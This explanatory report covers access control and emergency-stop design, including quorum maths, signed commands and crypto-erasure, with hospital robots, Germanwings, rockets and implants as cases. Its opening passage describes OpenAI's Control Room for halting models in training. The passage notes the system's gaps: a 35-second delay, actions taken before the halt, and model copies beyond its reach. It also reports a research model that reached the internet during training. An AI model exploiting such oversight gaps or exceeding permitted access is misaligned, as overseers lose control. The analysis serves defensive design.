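OpenAI has built a stop of this kind for its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs in which the company's researchers run models and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's account of its safeguards from training to release, published on 18 November 2026, also covers the system.

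凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that the system halts a job by refusing it permission to run inference, which is how the job gets more output from the model. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, the monitoring system either raises an alarm or pauses the job directly by sending its identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests inference, the inference engine checks whether it still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the system temporarily stores recent permissions instead of rechecking them for each request. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

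The check happens in the inference engine, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function into the job's own code, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A robot's red stop button is wired to bypass its navigation software on the same principle.

Jobs also stop if Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, because the inference engine then refuses requests until Control Room is working again. An attacker who can disable Control Room can therefore halt all of OpenAI's frontier research. That risk seems acceptable for research, where a lost day of training harms few people, but the same design could be dangerous for a service that hospitals rely on. Control Room doesn't cover OpenAI's public services, which run on a more centralised system with its own shutdown arrangements.

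The 35 seconds begin only after a person decides to stop the job or the monitoring system triggers a stop. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had up to 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. If both steps take the full time, the model keeps running for an hour after detection before the 35 seconds start, and the halt takes up only about 1 per cent of the total time.

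Stopping a job took longer in a real case. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but that OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI announced Control Room seven weeks later, so the delay doesn't show how quickly the new system works. Still, a faster way to halt the job would have saved little time unless OpenAI had also decided sooner to stop it. OpenAI has since added blocks on internet access at two independent layers, and its monitoring now stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

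In the 35 seconds before the halt took full effect, 10,000 agents each taking one action every five seconds could take 70,000 more actions. OpenAI has used up to that many agents together on one mathematics problem. Refusing further output also doesn't undo what a model has already done. A program it started may keep running, and a message it sent has already gone out. The halt also wouldn't reach a copy of the model running on someone else's computers, where no inference engine checks with Control Room.

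The figure is also a response time, not a probability of failure on demand. To estimate that probability, OpenAI would have to count how often the halt fails in realistic trials. If the halt worked in all of 300 independent trials, OpenAI could be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 100 attempts. OpenAI would need more than 5,000 trials without a failure to show that the halt is as reliable as the one-out-of-two red button, in which 5 per cent of faults are shared.

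## Deciding who may stop, restart, erase or read

Even a well-built stop path is useless if nobody on duty is allowed to use it. To prevent this, the hospital needs an access list that records who may stop or restart the robots, who may erase or read data, and under what conditions. The robots' supplier can't write this list because it doesn't know who works nights. AESIA expects the deployer to adapt the provider's oversight procedures to its own organisation, and recommends involving managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors.

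### Four powers with different risks

The list has to treat the four powers separately because their failures cause different harm:

| Power | If the wrong person uses it | If the right person can't use it | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Deliveries arrive late | A robot may injure someone | Many people |
| Restart | A robot may move while someone is in its way | Deliveries stay late | A few technicians |
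| Erase | Data may be gone for good | An old robot waits in a cupboard | Several people, acting together |
| Read | Patients' private details get out for good | A doctor treats a patient without knowing what she took | A few people, whose use someone reviews |

Anyone can be allowed to stop one robot because a technician can undo a mistaken stop in minutes. The command to stop the whole fleet delays every delivery at once, so only a handful of people should be able to send it. Microsoft (2026) gives similar advice about Intune, the tool that attackers used to erase Stryker's devices. It recommends limiting both what each administrator can do and which devices they can do it to.

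Restarting a system can injure someone, and the people most eager to restart it may not be the best judges of when that is safe. A ward manager with 20 late deliveries has a reason to restart the delivery robots too soon. The power to restart them should therefore go to technicians who can see the robots and aren't responsible for the deliveries.

Erasing and reading data can both do permanent harm, but they differ in urgency. A hospital can require several people to approve an erasure, since wiping an old robot can wait a week. But it has to let one doctor open a record alone, because she can't collect three signatures in an emergency. It can then limit how much she sees and have someone check the log afterwards, which the Norwegian hospitals failed to do.

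### What an entry contains

Each entry has seven fields: person, deputy, power, scope, method, expiry and last test.

The entry should name an individual wherever possible, because staff can't tell from a title such as "supervisor" whom to phone. For posts that change hands every shift, the entry can refer to a rota. Deputies need their own credentials. Otherwise they will share a password with the person they stand in for, and some actions will be logged under the wrong name.

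Each entry covers one power, so the hospital can withdraw someone's right to restart robots without affecting their right to stop them. The scope lists which robots or records the power covers. The entry lapses on the expiry date unless someone renews it. The last test is the date the person last used the method successfully.

Some of the invented hospital's entries might look like this:

| Person | Deputy | Power | Scope | Method | Expiry | Last test |
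|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone nearby | – | Stop | One robot | Red button | None | 1 December 2026 |
| Ruiz, day supervisor | Berg | Stop | All 40 robots | Control-room screen, card at the door | 31 March 2027 | 16 November 2026 |
| Khan, night supervisor | Osei | Stop | All 40 robots | Control-room screen, card at the door | 31 March 2027 | 17 November 2026, 03:00 |
| Novak, technician | Adler | Restart | One robot at a time, in sight | Key switch on the robot | 31 March 2027 | 16 November 2026 |
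| Any three of Ruiz, Novak, Lind, Sato and Moreau | The other two | Erase | One retired robot per request, weekdays 9:00 to 17:00 | Personal security keys | 31 March 2027 | 2 November 2026 |
| Duty doctor on the rota | Second doctor on the rota | Read | One patient's deliveries | Emergency access, with a reason | Four hours after each use | 20 November 2026 |
| Haas, network contractor | Peeters | Stop | The scheduler's network connection | Phone call, then a call back | 31 January 2027, when the contract ends | Never |

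Ruiz uses a door card to stop robots and a security key to approve erasures, so someone who steals the card can't approve anything. Nobody has tried the method listed in the contractor's row, and the hospital shouldn't count on it until someone does. Software that can halt the fleet by itself also needs an entry, with a named person responsible for it.

Anyone who can add a name to the list can give themselves every power on it, much as the Stryker attackers created a new administrator account. Changing the list should therefore require at least as many people as erasing data. The control room also needs a paper copy, because the supervisor may need the phone numbers when the servers are down.

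### How many people must agree

A quorum is a rule that k of n named people must agree before a command takes effect. Suppose five people hold a power. Each answers in time in 80 per cent of emergencies, and each has a 2 per cent chance per year of losing a credential to a thief. Assume for now that all these events are independent. If p is the probability that one person answers, the probability that at least k of n answer is

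P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n.

If two of five people must answer, the command fails only when nobody or just one person does. The probability that nobody answers is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, and the probability that exactly one person does is 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0064. The command therefore goes out with probability 1 − 0.00672, or about 99.3 per cent. Using 0.02 per credential in the formula, instead of 0.8 per person, gives the chance that thieves obtain at least k credentials in a year.

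| Rule | Command goes out when needed | Open to misuse in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 99.97% | 9.6% |
| Two of five | 99.3% | 0.38% |
| Three of five | 94.2% | 0.008% |

Requiring approval from only one of five people suits a reversible stop. If the hospital needs the fleet command in ten emergencies a year, the command fails about once in 300 years when one approval is required, once in 15 years when two are required, and more than once every two years when three are required. By requiring only one, the hospital accepts that a thief could halt the fleet about once a decade.

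Requiring two of five people to authorise the fleet stop would be better than requiring one only if a malicious stop did at least 70 per cent as much harm as a failed one. With one emergency a year, that threshold drops to 7 per cent. A hospital that rarely needs the fleet stop therefore has more reason to require a second person, but requiring one is still better if a failed stop means a crushed patient and a malicious stop means late tablets.

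Requiring three of five holders to approve a request suits erasure. About one request in 17 fails at the first attempt, but the holders can try again the next day. If the outcomes on the two days are independent, 99.7 per cent of requests succeed within two days. Retrying the next day doesn't work for an emergency stop, because the emergency is over by then.

Adding people who can each halt the fleet alone soon stops helping. The chance of reaching nobody is already negligible with five, and having ten raises the yearly chance of a theft to 18 per cent.

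The misuse figures also depend on the assumption that a stolen credential works for the rest of the year. If the hospital cancels each stolen credential within a month, the figure for two of five falls from 0.38 to about 0.07 per cent, because the thief has less time to get a second. Fast cancellation reduces misuse much less under one of five, because the thief needs only one credential.

### When absences or thefts coincide

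In practice the five people have things in common. They may use the same phone network or attend the same training day, and a single server may issue all their credentials. Suppose a phone failure makes all five unreachable in 2 per cent of emergencies, and there is an extra 1 per cent chance per year that an attacker breaks into the server and gets every credential at once:

| Rule | Command goes out when needed | Open to misuse in a given year |
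|---|---|---|
| One of five | 98.0% | 10.5% |
| Two of five | 97.3% | 1.4% |
| Three of five | 92.3% | 1.0% |

When only one of the five holders is required, the command now fails more than 60 times as often as before. Requiring three is 130 times as open to misuse as before, and barely safer than requiring two. Requiring a fourth would hardly help, just as a third identical channel hardly helps a stop circuit with shared faults. The hospital would gain more by keeping one holder in the building at all times and issuing some of the security keys through a separate system.

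Approvers' judgements can also be correlated. If four colleagues approve whatever Ruiz asks for, a thief needs to steal only Ruiz's credential to get all four approvals. Each approver should therefore check the request against something the requester didn't supply, such as the pharmacy's own list of retired robots.

### A second administrator for destructive commands

Intune can require a second person to approve commands like the one that erased Stryker's devices. According to Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval*, one administrator submits a request with a reason, and a member of a designated group approves or rejects it. If the request is approved, the first administrator must then confirm the command before it takes effect. The rule can cover wiping, retiring and deleting devices. Even an administrator with the highest rights cannot approve their own request.

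A security consultant reports in TrustedSec's *The Privileged Roles Nobody Talks About* that most of the environments they assess haven't enabled this protection. This is one consultant's experience, and organisations that hire security consultants may not be typical.

Three days after the attack on Stryker, Microsoft recommended requiring a second approval for device wipes, scripts and changes to administrators' roles. Requiring it for role changes makes it harder for a thief to create the second approver. For the same reason, the hospital should restrict who can add members to the group of approvers.

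Intune's approval process is too slow for an emergency stop. Microsoft warns that Intune doesn't notify approvers of new requests, so anyone in a hurry has to phone them. That delay is acceptable for wiping an old robot. Requests expire if nobody processes them within three days, which keeps someone from later approving a forgotten one by mistake.

Setting up approvals in the wrong order can also lock everyone out. If an organisation requires approval for role changes before it has given the approvers their roles, nobody can approve the change that would assign those roles. Microsoft's remedy is to delete the approval rule, wait a few minutes, assign the roles and create the rule again.

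### Emergency accounts

The duty doctor's emergency access works through her normal login. Technicians need a separate emergency account, reserved for when the login system itself fails. Microsoft's guidance on these accounts lists several ways to lose normal access. The service that checks identities may fail, a phone outage may block the codes that administrators need to sign in, or the last person with full rights may leave. Administrators can also be locked out if they all need approval to activate their rights and nobody has the active rights to give it.

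Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts. They shouldn't depend on the organisation's own login servers, and they should use a different sign-in method from the administrators' everyday accounts. If administrators normally confirm logins on their phones, the emergency accounts can use a physical security key. Microsoft also exempts these accounts from rules that could block a sign-in, such as a rule against unapproved computers.

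The resulting account has full rights and fewer barriers than usual, so its protection depends heavily on where the key is kept. Microsoft suggests storing keys in fireproof safes in separate places that several authorised people can reach. The hospital could also put each key in a numbered, tamper-evident bag, so that a quick weekly check will show whether anyone has opened it.

Emergency accounts are normally shared, so the login record shows that someone used an account but not who. Microsoft mentions personal emergency accounts as an alternative that makes people more accountable and lets them work remotely. If the hospital prefers shared accounts, it needs a separate record of who opens the safe, such as the signatures of two people who open it together.

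Every sign-in to an emergency account should alert other administrators at once. Microsoft's sample alert is set to the highest severity level and has a threshold of zero, so a single sign-in triggers it. Someone then has to find out whether the account was used in a drill, used in a real emergency or misused, and compare what the person did with what the emergency required. Because sign-ins should be rare, the reviewers can look at every one.

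Automatic expiry is harder to get right. Microsoft says that the credentials must not expire and that the account's rights should stay permanently active, because otherwise an administrator might open the safe in a crisis and find a key that no longer works. The hospital can limit the length of each session instead. For example, the system could disconnect the account four hours after each sign-in unless a second person extends the session, and the key would still work next time.

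Unlike a key that expires, a key that is replaced regularly works until the new one is ready. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends replacing credentials every 90 days, or immediately after a change of staff. If someone forgets to replace them, the account stays usable but is exposed for longer.

### Leavers, night shifts and contractors

When staff or contractors leave, the hospital has to cancel their logins and check that they can no longer reach emergency credentials or devices. Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities and colleges, advises this second check. Microsoft recommends also changing the combination of any safe they could open, and reviewing the list of authorised people at least every 90 days and whenever the IT staff changes.

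Removing a departing holder without naming a successor creates the opposite problem. If one of the five holders leaves, a three-of-five rule becomes three of four, and the chance of getting three answers falls from 94 to 82 per cent. After a second departure, all three remaining holders must answer, and the chance falls to 51 per cent. The successor should be on the list, with a working credential, before the departing holder's last day. If a holder is dismissed, however, the hospital may have to cancel their access within minutes and rely on the deputy.

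People are harder to reach at night. If each holder answers with probability 0.5 instead of 0.8, the one-of-five, two-of-five and three-of-five rules deliver a command 97, 81 and 50 per cent of the time. Even the one-of-five rule then fails in one emergency out of 32. The remedy is to give the fleet command to someone already at work in the control room, with a deputy elsewhere in the building who can take over during breaks.

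Nobody needs to be on call at night to approve erasure. The sample list allows it only during office hours, so a command at 3:00 would fail even with three valid keys. A patient thief could wait until the office opened, but a night-time attack like the one on Stryker would then have to happen while people are watching.

The list should name individual contractors, not just their firm, because the firm may change staff without telling the hospital. Each contractor's entry should expire no later than the contract. The network contractor in the sample list can cut the scheduler's connection but can't restart robots or read records. Before asking for the cut, the hospital calls back on a known number, which takes a minute and stops a caller who is falsely claiming to be a supervisor. This delay is acceptable because staff in the building have faster ways to stop the robots.

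### The cockpit door of Germanwings flight 9525

A power is of little use if somebody else can block it. On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings Airbus A320 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf when the captain left the cockpit. Within half a minute, the co-pilot had set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. About four minutes after the captain left, someone outside sounded the cockpit buzzer to request entry, then called on the intercom, knocked and finally struck the door violently. Six and a half minutes after the buzzer, the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

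The French accident investigation agency, BEA, concluded in its *Final Report Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016) that the co-pilot, who had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, crashed the aircraft deliberately. The captain was authorized to override the autopilot, but he could not reach the controls because a bullet-resistant door kept him out of the cockpit.

The cockpit door had a keypad outside that accepted a normal code and an emergency code. The normal code sounded a buzzer for one second, and someone in the cockpit then had to unlock the door. The emergency code sounded the buzzer for 15 seconds and then unlocked the door for five seconds, unless someone inside moved a switch to "lock". Moving the switch also disabled the keypad for five minutes, and moving it again started another five minutes.

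This arrangement let the crew in if the pilot was unconscious and couldn't move the switch, and it let a conscious pilot keep out a hijacker who had learned the code. It didn't protect against a conscious pilot who was himself the danger. BEA's timeline of the descent lists a single one-second buzz, which the co-pilot only had to ignore. If someone had entered the emergency code, he could have refused it.

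The lock was there to keep attackers out of the cockpit. Regulators required reinforced doors for this purpose after the attacks of 11 September 2001. BEA considered letting pilots open the door from outside with a fingerprint or a key, and moving the door so that the toilet would be on the cockpit side. It found that these changes would weaken security, or add cost with little or no security benefit. It wrote that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides", judged an attack from the cabin to be the greater danger, and recommended no change to the door.

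That judgement is hard to check because nobody can count the hijackings that locked doors have deterred. BEA also lists a case similar to Germanwings, a 2013 crash in Namibia that killed 33 people. The captain was alone in the cockpit, and the recorder picked up repeated knocking.

European regulators left the cockpit door as it was and changed the procedure. Three days after the Germanwings crash, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, recommended keeping two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. A flight attendant could then open the door, and BEA thought another person's presence might deter a suicidal pilot. BEA also warned that the rule couldn't fully prevent suicide and gave one more person access to the cockpit. In 2016 EASA left the decision to the airlines. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, had required a cabin crew member to stay in the cockpit when a pilot left, but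 later changed that procedure, according to AirlineGeeks' *A321 Flew 10 Minutes With No Pilot Supervision* (2025).

On 17 February 2024 a Lufthansa co-pilot became severely ill 36 seconds after the captain had left him alone in the cockpit. *Technical report IN-001/2024* (2024), by the Spanish accident investigators CIAIAC, describes how the captain came back about eight minutes later, got no response to repeated requests to enter, and used the emergency code for the door. The sick co-pilot opened the door by hand before the code's delay ran out. The emergency code was meant for this danger, but the aircraft had flown for about ten minutes with nobody fit to control it.

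In May 2026 EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) restored the recommendation to keep two people in the cockpit. It cites experience in the United States, China and Japan, where the rule is mandatory, and at European airlines that adopted it voluntarily. EASA thinks the rule works if airlines choose and train the second person properly, and judges that any new risks don't outweigh the risk of a pilot being locked out. The recommendation is still not binding, and EASA continues to consider the reinforced doors essential.

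A cockpit is a hard case because whoever controls it can do everything, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. The hospital can separate the powers to stop, restart, erase and read. Someone in the control room may need to refuse a restart, an erasure or a request to read, but nobody needs the power to refuse a stop. If a supervisor locks the control-room door from inside, the nurses' red buttons must still work, and a second person elsewhere must still be able to halt the fleet.

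## Protecting the stop command and the data behind it

Under the access list, Khan may halt the fleet at night. But a robot in a corridor receives only a radio message, and its software must check from that message whether Khan sent it.

### Signing a command

A digital signature solves most of this problem. The control-room computer holds a private key, a long secret number, and every robot holds the matching public key. The computer uses the private key to calculate a signature for each message, and the robot uses the public key to check it. If someone changes even one character of the message, the check fails. The brake messages on American freight trains lack this protection.

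Giving both sides the same secret key takes less computing, but every robot then contains a key that can create commands as well as check them. A thief who takes one robot apart can command the other 39 if all 40 share a key, but only the stolen one if each robot has its own.

Anderson warned in *Who controls the off switch?* (2010) that utilities were starting to install hundreds of millions of smart meters with a remote off switch, mainly to move customers who didn't pay their bills to prepayment. In the design the paper discusses, the supplier signs a first message that gives the meter a shared key, then uses that key for each "off" and "on" command. Shared keys suit gas meters because the meters must run for 15 years on one AA battery, and their slow processors might need a minute for a single public-key operation. An attacker could drain the batteries by making a country's gas meters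 perform thousands of these operations.

A signature proves which key signed a command, but not that the person using the key meant well. Anderson suggests that an activist might get a job at the energy company instead of breaking in. The hospital can at least keep its private key in a chip that signs messages and never releases the key. An intruder then has to sign commands through the control-room computer and can't copy the key to use elsewhere.

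If the key leaks anyway, the robots need a way to accept a new one. Anderson suggests building two public keys into each meter, one of them a spare. The spare's private key might stay in a bank vault until the energy regulator persuades a court to release it. The hospital could keep its spare private key in a safe and use it only to replace the main key.

### Replayed and delayed commands

An attacker can reuse a genuine message if the system still accepts it. In Anderson's simplified notation, the command that restores a customer's supply contains only the word "on" and an amount, 100 kilowatt-hours. If a real meter accepted such a command, a customer could record it and replay it to get free electricity. The authentication would still be valid because the message had not changed.

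The usual defence against replayed commands is to number them. Each robot stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any command whose number isn't higher. It has to keep this number in memory that survives a reboot, or an attacker could restart the robot and replay old commands.

Numbering commands doesn't protect against delay. An attacker could block and record a "restart" command to a robot, then release it an hour later, when a technician has a hand near the wheels. The robot would obey because it has never received that number before. Each command therefore also needs an expiry time, perhaps ten seconds after the control room sends it.

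Both checks can make a genuine stop fail. If a robot's clock runs 15 seconds fast, it rejects every command as expired. If technicians restore the control-room computer from last month's backup, it resumes numbering from last month's figure, and all 40 robots reject its commands as old. The heartbeats can carry the time and the latest command number, so that a mismatch raises an alarm before anyone needs to stop the robots.

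The hospital can also check stops less strictly than other commands. A robot that detects a fault in its clock could still obey a correctly signed stop with a new number, but refuse to restart or erase anything. An attacker could exploit this by delivering a stop late, which would delay some medicines, but rejecting a genuine stop could injure someone.

### Limiting what one command can reach

Anderson describes a worst case in which an attacker takes over a country's central meter control and switches off the power to tens of millions of homes. The attacker then changes the meters' keys to ones the suppliers don't know, so the meters reject every command to switch back on. Electricians have to bypass the meters by hand, and some homes have no power for weeks.

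One remedy would let a second energy company take over the meters of a company that had lost its key. But a thief with the second company's key could then seize the first company's meters too. Anderson considers requiring approval from two companies, or from one company and the regulator, whose equipment would normally allow only a few thousand takeovers a day. This limit would slow legitimate takeovers as much as attacks, and at 5,000 a day, moving 4 million customers to another company would take 800 days. Someone must therefore be able to raise the limit in a crisis, and that person's credentials would become a target.

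The hospital can set a different limit for each command:

| Command | Robots reached by one command | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| Park or halt the fleet | 40 | None |
| Restart | 1, in sight of the technician | Ten minutes' observation before the next |
| Install new software | 2 | A day's wait, then 10, then the rest |
| Erase | 1 retired robot | Approval, then a week's wait |

Limiting how many robots one command can stop would achieve little. If the limit were ten, a thief could still stop all forty with four commands, which takes seconds. If the system also required a one-minute wait between commands, the last ten robots would keep running for three extra minutes in a real emergency.

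The same kind of limit is very effective for erasure. If the attackers at Stryker had faced a cap of 100 erasures an hour that they couldn't raise, they could have erased about 300 devices in three hours instead of 80,000.

Installing software updates in stages is important because a faulty update can disable a machine as thoroughly as an attacker can. Anderson points out that an internet provider can repair 100 disabled routers in a few hours, whereas the same fault in 8 million electricity meters would be a catastrophe. If a hospital updates two of its 40 robots first and the update makes them ignore stop commands, technicians can find out while the other 38 still run the old version.

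Designers also have to look for other commands that can have the same effect as a stop, and protect them as strongly as the stop command. An attacker who can't switch off a prepayment meter might set the price so high that the customer's credit runs out almost at once. In the hospital, someone without permission to stop the fleet could set the robots' maximum speed to zero.

Sometimes a company can do without the dangerous command. Anderson suggests that when electricity is scarce, instead of cutting off customers who have agreed to interruptions, a supplier could raise their price from 15 to 150 pence per kilowatt-hour for two hours. This gives them a reason to switch to batteries but leaves the supply on. If suppliers don't need to cut anyone off remotely to save power, attackers have less to abuse.

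### When a stop needs no login

A local stop button should need no login if the person pressing it has to stand next to the machine, the button affects only that machine or its immediate surroundings, and someone can reverse the effect without lasting harm. The robots' red button meets these conditions.

Local buttons that start things are harder to leave open to everyone. Giving every household an emergency "on" switch would undo an attack on the meters, but Anderson rejects this as a complete answer because criminals might use it to avoid paying. As a compromise, many prepayment meters have a red button that gives customers about 20 more kilowatt-hours when their credit runs out. Anyone in the house can press it, but they can misuse only that amount.

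### Implanted heart devices

An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart when its rhythm becomes dangerous, and a pacemaker keeps the heart beating steadily. Doctors adjust these devices by radio. An attacker who could send the same commands might switch off a patient's treatment, so the implant should reject commands from strangers. But a patient who collapses abroad can't tell the emergency doctor a password. Designers can give the doctor access in several ways, all of which have weaknesses.

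A master key to all implants, held by every hospital, would work immediately and without a network. However, a thief who extracted it from one second-hand programming device could access every patient's implant, and replacing the key would require updating every implant. The manufacturer could instead run a hotline that releases one patient's key at a time and records who asked for it. But the hotline would not work without a telephone connection, and a caller could pretend to be a doctor.

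The patient can also carry the key on a card, a bracelet or a tattoo. But people lose cards, a bracelet reveals to strangers that its wearer has an implant, and a tattoo is hard to change once someone has photographed it.

Another approach is for an implant to accept emergency commands only from very close by. It can judge distance by how long a reply takes, which is harder to fake than signal strength, because a powerful transmitter across the street can imitate a weak one at the bedside. A radio signal crosses 10 centimetres in a third of a nanosecond, which is difficult for a small implant to measure. Sound is easier to time because it takes about 65 microseconds to cross 10 centimetres of body tissue, roughly 200,000 times as long. An attacker on a crowded train could still get close enough, but would have to be there in person and could reach only one patient at a time.

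An implant can use the patient's heartbeat as a password. The doctor's device touches the skin and measures the small irregularities between beats, and the implant compares them with its own measurements. Someone at a distance shouldn't be able to measure these irregularities, although a good camera might detect the pulse in a person's face. A more serious problem is that during cardiac arrest, when the doctor needs access most, there may be no heartbeat to compare.

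Finally, the patient can wear a small guard device that blocks strangers' commands, and the doctor can take it off to gain access in an emergency. A patient who forgets the guard or lets its battery run down has no protection. The doctor also has to recognise the guard and know to remove it.

Some of these objections are weaker if the implant separates its functions. A doctor could need only to be close to the implant to read its settings or suspend shocks for a few minutes, after which it would return to its normal programme. A magnet held over the implant can already suspend shocks in this way on many defibrillators. Permanent changes could still require a key. The implant should also check that the other device is close before it performs any energy-intensive calculation. Otherwise, an attacker could drain its battery, as Anderson fears for gas meters, and replacing an implant's battery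 takes surgery.

### Rockets that a command destroys

A rocket that veers towards a town can't simply be stopped in flight, so safety staff at the launch site send a command that ends the flight, for example by breaking open the fuel tanks. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), written for American military test ranges and NASA, requires this action to be irrevocable. The rocket may kill people on the ground if the command fails, and activating it by mistake destroys a working rocket.

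The standard requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999, with 95 per cent confidence. To prove this by trials alone, engineers would need about 3,000 successful terminations without a failure, because a system with a reliability of 0.999 has just under a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 2,995 times in a row. Since destroying that many rockets in tests isn't feasible, the Range Commanders Council considers the requirement met if the builder follows its design rules, tests the components thoroughly and checks the whole system before flight. The reliability figure is therefore a prediction based on the parts and design rather than an observed rate.

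The ground equipment that sends the stop command matters as much as the receiver on the rocket. An older edition of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) applied the same 0.999 reliability requirement to the ground equipment. If the sender and receiver each fail once in 1,000 attempts, about two in 1,000 commands will fail.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, allows less reliable systems where a failure would do less harm. It measures harm as the average number of casualties expected if a particular failure happens. The FAA's draft *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025) proposes a reliability of 0.9 with 95 per cent confidence when that average is between 0.001 and 0.01. About 29 trials without a failure would be enough to show this. Above 0.01 the rocket needs a highly reliable system, and at 0.001 or below it doesn't need a system at all.

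The FAA defines reliability as terminating the flight when required and not terminating it otherwise. A single score for both can hide whether a system tends to miss required stops or to stop unnecessarily, so the hospital should record the two kinds of failure separately.

Safety staff must send an "arm" command before the receiver will accept "terminate". On older receivers, each command is a particular combination of radio tones. This protects against noise and operator slips, but not against someone who knows the sequence, which is in the public standard.

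The ranges have known about such weaknesses since at least April 2000, when they began the work that led to the Range Commanders Council's *Enhanced Flight Termination System Study* (2002). The study looked for a remedy to "the vulnerabilities of the current flight termination systems" and compared seven technical approaches, one of them encrypted. The National Security Agency helped to find an acceptable security method. Newer receivers process digital messages, and the ranges release the message format only to people with suitable credentials. A secret format slows attackers down, but it may leak over the years, so the protection should depend on keys that the ranges can change.

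Checking a digital message takes very little time. A newer receiver must act within a thousandth of a second of receiving a complete command, and most ranges accept up to a quarter of a second from command to termination. A signature therefore adds almost nothing to the stopping time if the hospital's supervisor doesn't have to type a password.

The standard also separates the people who can end the flight from those with a stake in its success. Range safety staff control the consoles, including any keys and interlocks, and the organisation flying the vehicle needs their approval to activate the system.

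Some rockets destroy themselves if they lose the command signal, so anyone who can jam the signal can destroy the rocket. Builders can connect two receivers so that neither acts on a lost signal unless the other has lost it too. This keeps one broken receiver from destroying the rocket, but it doesn't help if a jammer blocks the signal to both. This connection must never block a command from the ground, so a person can still end the flight when the automatic system would not.

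An autonomous system uses onboard computers to determine when to end the flight, so it doesn't need a radio command that someone could forge. But it depends on position data, and false data could make it destroy a sound rocket or let a dangerous one keep flying. The Range Commanders Council requires at least two independent tracking sources and specific approval before such a system replaces the command link.

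Rocket safety systems separate stopping from destroying where possible. On liquid-fuel rockets, the safety official must be able to shut down the engines before destroying the vehicle. If there is a crew, the ground equipment provides any delay between the two steps that they need to escape.

### Why a stop should not erase

A nurse who knows that the red stop button wipes the robot's memory may hesitate to press it. The wipe would also destroy the evidence of what went wrong, which could benefit whoever caused the accident. Separate controls for stopping and erasing avoid both problems and let the hospital keep the stop easy to use while making erasure slow.

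The strongest objection to this arrangement is that a device may be captured before anyone can approve erasing it. An aid worker may carry a phone with the names of people a militia wants to find. If armed men approach, she has seconds to erase it and can't collect three approvals. Stryker's erase command existed for a milder version of this danger, the theft of a laptop or phone.

Whether a device should erase itself depends on how often the trigger really means capture. Let p be the probability that it does, D the harm if the captor reads the data, and L the harm if the owner loses the data to a false alarm. Automatic erasure is worthwhile if

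p × D > (1 − p) × L

Suppose staff press the robots' red buttons 200 times a year, and one of those presses happens during a theft. Then p is 0.005, and erasing the records at each press is worthwhile only if disclosure is more than 199 times as harmful as losing them. Suppose instead that opening a robot's casing outside the workshop triggers erasure, and that nine in ten such openings are thefts. Erasure is then worthwhile if disclosure is more than one ninth as harmful as the loss.

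The risk of capture therefore justifies letting one person erase a device quickly, but not combining stop and erase in one button. The aid worker may want to switch off her phone every night without losing her contacts, and she may need to erase it while it is already off, so she needs a separate erase control that works only on that phone. Similarly, the hospital can set a robot to erase its data when its casing is opened, as long as no remote command can imitate that trigger for the whole fleet.

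If opening a robot's casing erases its memory, someone who wants to hide why the robot hit a patient could open the casing on purpose. The robot should therefore send its logs to a separate server as it works, so that its own memory never holds the only copy.

### Destroying the key instead of the data

Overwriting a 500-gigabyte disk at 100 megabytes a second takes 83 minutes, and a thief could remove the disk before it finishes. If a robot has encrypted all its data from the start, it can destroy the encryption key instead. A typical key is 32 bytes long and can be erased in a fraction of a second. The encrypted data stays on the disk, but nobody can read it because there are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, too many to try.

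This works only if every copy of the key is destroyed, including any in the robot's working memory, a backup or a technician's files. Ordinary flash storage, the kind in phones and memory cards, is poorly suited to holding the key because it often writes new data to a fresh location and leaves the old data behind. A dedicated security chip that can overwrite its own memory is safer. If the robot calculates its key from a four-digit code, destroying the key doesn't protect the data, because a thief can recreate the key by trying at most 10,000 codes.

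Destroying keys also makes an attack easier. In Anderson's worst case, the attacker makes the meters useless to their owners just by changing the keys. If the hospital encrypted all its delivery records with one key, an intruder could destroy years of records by erasing its 32 bytes.

Encrypting less data with each key limits this damage. If each robot uses a new key every day, 40 robots use 1,200 keys in 30 days, and losing one key makes only one robot's records for one day unreadable. The hospital can also delete a single day's video on schedule by destroying that day's keys, without affecting the rest. It usually stores these keys encrypted under a main key, which then needs the strictest protection.

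### Delayed deletion and separate backups

For routine deletion, the hospital can lock a key for a week before destroying it. During that week nobody can read the data, but anyone on the erasure list can cancel the request. The system notifies everyone on the list of each request through a channel the requester doesn't control. Anderson suggests a similar delay of about 14 days before a meter moves to prepayment, so that an attack would become obvious before it took effect.

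A delay isn't always possible. Anderson notes that power cuts during a shortage can't wait 14 days. The aid worker can't wait either. Police in the EU will have to delete certain biometric data immediately if an authority refuses to approve their search. Those cases need their own procedure, limited to one device or one search.

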